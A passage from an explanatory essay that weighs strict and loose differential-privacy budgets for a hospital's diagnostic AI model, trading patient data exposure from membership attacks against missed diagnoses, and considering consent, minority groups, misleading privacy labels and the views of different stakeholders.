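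Now add a loose budget that costs only one missed case a year and stops 70% of the exposures.

| Training | Extra missed cases per year | Expected exposures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 10 |
| Loose budget | 1 | 3 |
| Strict budget | 20 | 0 |

Compared with ordinary training, the loose budget prevents seven exposures but adds one missed case, so it is worth using if an exposure is at least a seventh as bad as a missed case. Moving from the loose budget to the strict one prevents three more exposures but adds 19 missed cases, which makes sense only if an exposure is more than 6.3 times as bad as a missed case. Between those two thresholds, the loose budget is the best of the three options.

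That result depends on the loose budget stopping 70% of the exposures. If it stopped only 10%, it would be the best choice only for weights between 1 and about 2.1. The 70% figure may be optimistic, since the loosest private model in Aerni and colleagues' experiments lost some accuracy and still left most of the highly exposed photographs detectable.

A better attack could also later defeat the noise added under the loose budget. If the hospital thinks there is an even chance of that, the loose budget leaves 6.5 expected exposures a year. The loose budget is still better than ordinary training for anyone who thinks an exposure is at least 0.3 times as bad as a missed case, but the strict budget becomes the best choice when an exposure is considered 2.9 times as bad as a missed case, instead of 6.3 times.

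The break-even weight also depends on how long the model is used and how long attackers have access to it. Strict privacy causes new missed diagnoses every year, but an attacker can reveal the same secret only once. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 65%, so strict privacy would prevent 65 exposures and cause 200 missed diagnoses, which raises the break-even weight from 2 to about 3. Publishing the model can lower the weight. If doctors use it for three years but copies circulate for twenty, strict privacy would prevent 88 exposures and cause 60 missed diagnoses, and the weight falls to 0.7.

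The hospital can also reduce the risk without adding noise. If keeping the model on its own servers reduced the chance of attack from 10% to 2%, only two exposures a year would remain, with no loss of accuracy. Strict privacy would then be worth adding only if an exposure were ten times as bad as a missed case. Fredrikson and colleagues likewise suggest strict access control where a model cannot be both private and useful.

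### Who gains and who carries the risk

The calculation adds up harms to different people. The 100 exposed patients are in the training data, and the 20 missed cases are among people who come for screening later. One argument for this is that today's patients benefit from models trained on earlier patients' records, so it is fair for them to take a similar risk. Another is that someone who did not know which group they would be in might accept the option with the least expected harm.

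However, the patients whose data is exposed may never be screened at that hospital, and a company may sell the model in another country. The hospital would then be using some patients' secrets to benefit strangers. But if it added noise, it would be equally responsible for the cases missed as a result. The warfarin study suggests a useful minimum standard, which is that future patients should do no worse with a private model than with no model. If a private model meets that standard, patients lose only a possible improvement, which is easier to justify than making their present care worse.

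Differential privacy may reduce a model's accuracy more for minority patients, who also tend to be more exposed without it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases come from a minority group, which also accounts for half of the exposed patients. Of the 20 extra missed cases, 8 are in this group and 12 are among everyone else. The totals stay the same, but the noise causes the model to miss an extra 8% of the group's cases, compared with 1.3% of everyone else's.

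Even so, the group may have more reason to want strict privacy. It gives up 8 diagnoses to prevent 5 expected exposures, so it benefits on balance if an exposure is more than 1.6 times as bad as a missed diagnosis. The majority gives up 12 diagnoses to prevent 5 exposures, which raises the threshold to 2.4. If everybody thinks an exposure is twice as bad as a missed diagnosis, the group should prefer the stricter privacy budget and the majority the looser one.

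Abowd and Schmutte compare a single ε for everyone to equal protection under the law. Everyone gets the same privacy guarantee, but some people benefit or lose more from it than others. In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) propose showing data controllers how a given ε affects the relative disclosure risk of the people in their dataset. A hospital could compare these risks with each group's missed diagnoses, which might lead it to collect more data from a minority group before changing ε.

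### Consent

The patients in the warfarin data had agreed to the use of their de-identified records, but many patients whose records are used in medical AI never get that choice. For the chest X-ray and CT models of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, both ethics committees waived consent because the studies used existing records.

There are good reasons for such waivers, since tracing tens of thousands of former patients is often impossible, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, which could make the model worse for those who don't reply. But a waiver is easiest to defend when the risk is very small, and membership attacks have shown that ordinary training can leave a few patients almost completely exposed. A hospital that does not ask for permission therefore has a stronger duty to limit the risk, and a small ε for each patient is one of the few ways to prove that it has done so.

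Patient consent would not be enough to justify a choice of epsilon. Surveys found that people often misunderstand descriptions of differential privacy, so patients may consent without understanding the risk. A patient who consents also accepts a risk on behalf of relatives, who share some of the patient's genes. Laura Carmichael of the University of Southampton argues in SYNTHEMA's *The Role of Automated Privacy Risk Assessment in Trustworthy Medical AI* (2026) that assessing privacy risk is only one part of earning public trust, alongside openness, public participation and clear rules.

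### Fair compromise or misleading label

The argument for loose privacy budgets is that they can prevent real harm with little downside. In the worked example, rejecting the loose budget because its guarantee is weak would leave seven more patients exposed each year.

The case against large values of epsilon is that people may believe their data is better protected than it is. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a privacy budget (epsilon) of 1 when it first used differential privacy, but the system allowed 16 per day.

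A misleading label can do harm even if the noise works. Suppose the hospital publishes its loosely trained model because it has been told the model is "differentially private", and the yearly chance of attack rises from 10% to 40%. The noise still prevents 70% of the exposures an attack would cause, but the expected number is now 12 a year, compared with 10 for the ordinary model behind access controls.

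Using differential privacy with a large epsilon as a precaution is therefore a fair compromise, but presenting it as a guarantee is misleading. If patients or an ethics committee would withdraw their approval after an accurate description of the noise and its limits, their approval was based on the label "differentially private" rather than on the protection provided.

### What different people would weigh most

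Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call the choice of privacy budget "a matter of policy" and the trade-off between privacy and accuracy a subject for ethical, societal and political debate. The table separates claims that sources support from claims that seem likely.

| Person | Supported by sources | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | In surveys, people were less willing to share data as ε rose, and valued accurate screening | The sensitivity of the diagnosis would matter most to someone in the training data, and missed cases to someone awaiting a result |
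| Clinician | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues consider wrong diagnoses and discrimination unacceptable in medicine. Wu and colleagues mention anecdotal concern among medical professionals about attacks that infer genes | Missed cases would come first, especially if no doctor checks the model's results |
| Regulator | Device regulators compare health benefits with health risks, and European data protection authorities look at the risk to every person in the data | Both would prefer evidence they can check, which favours a proven limit over an estimated chance of attack |
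| Ethicist | Cyffers rejects treating privacy merely as a way to collect more data | Consent and the unequal distribution of harm would matter more than the total |

Regulators could therefore disagree about the same screening model. A device regulator might reject the strict privacy budget because of the 20 missed cases, while a data protection authority might reject ordinary training because of the 100 exposed patients.
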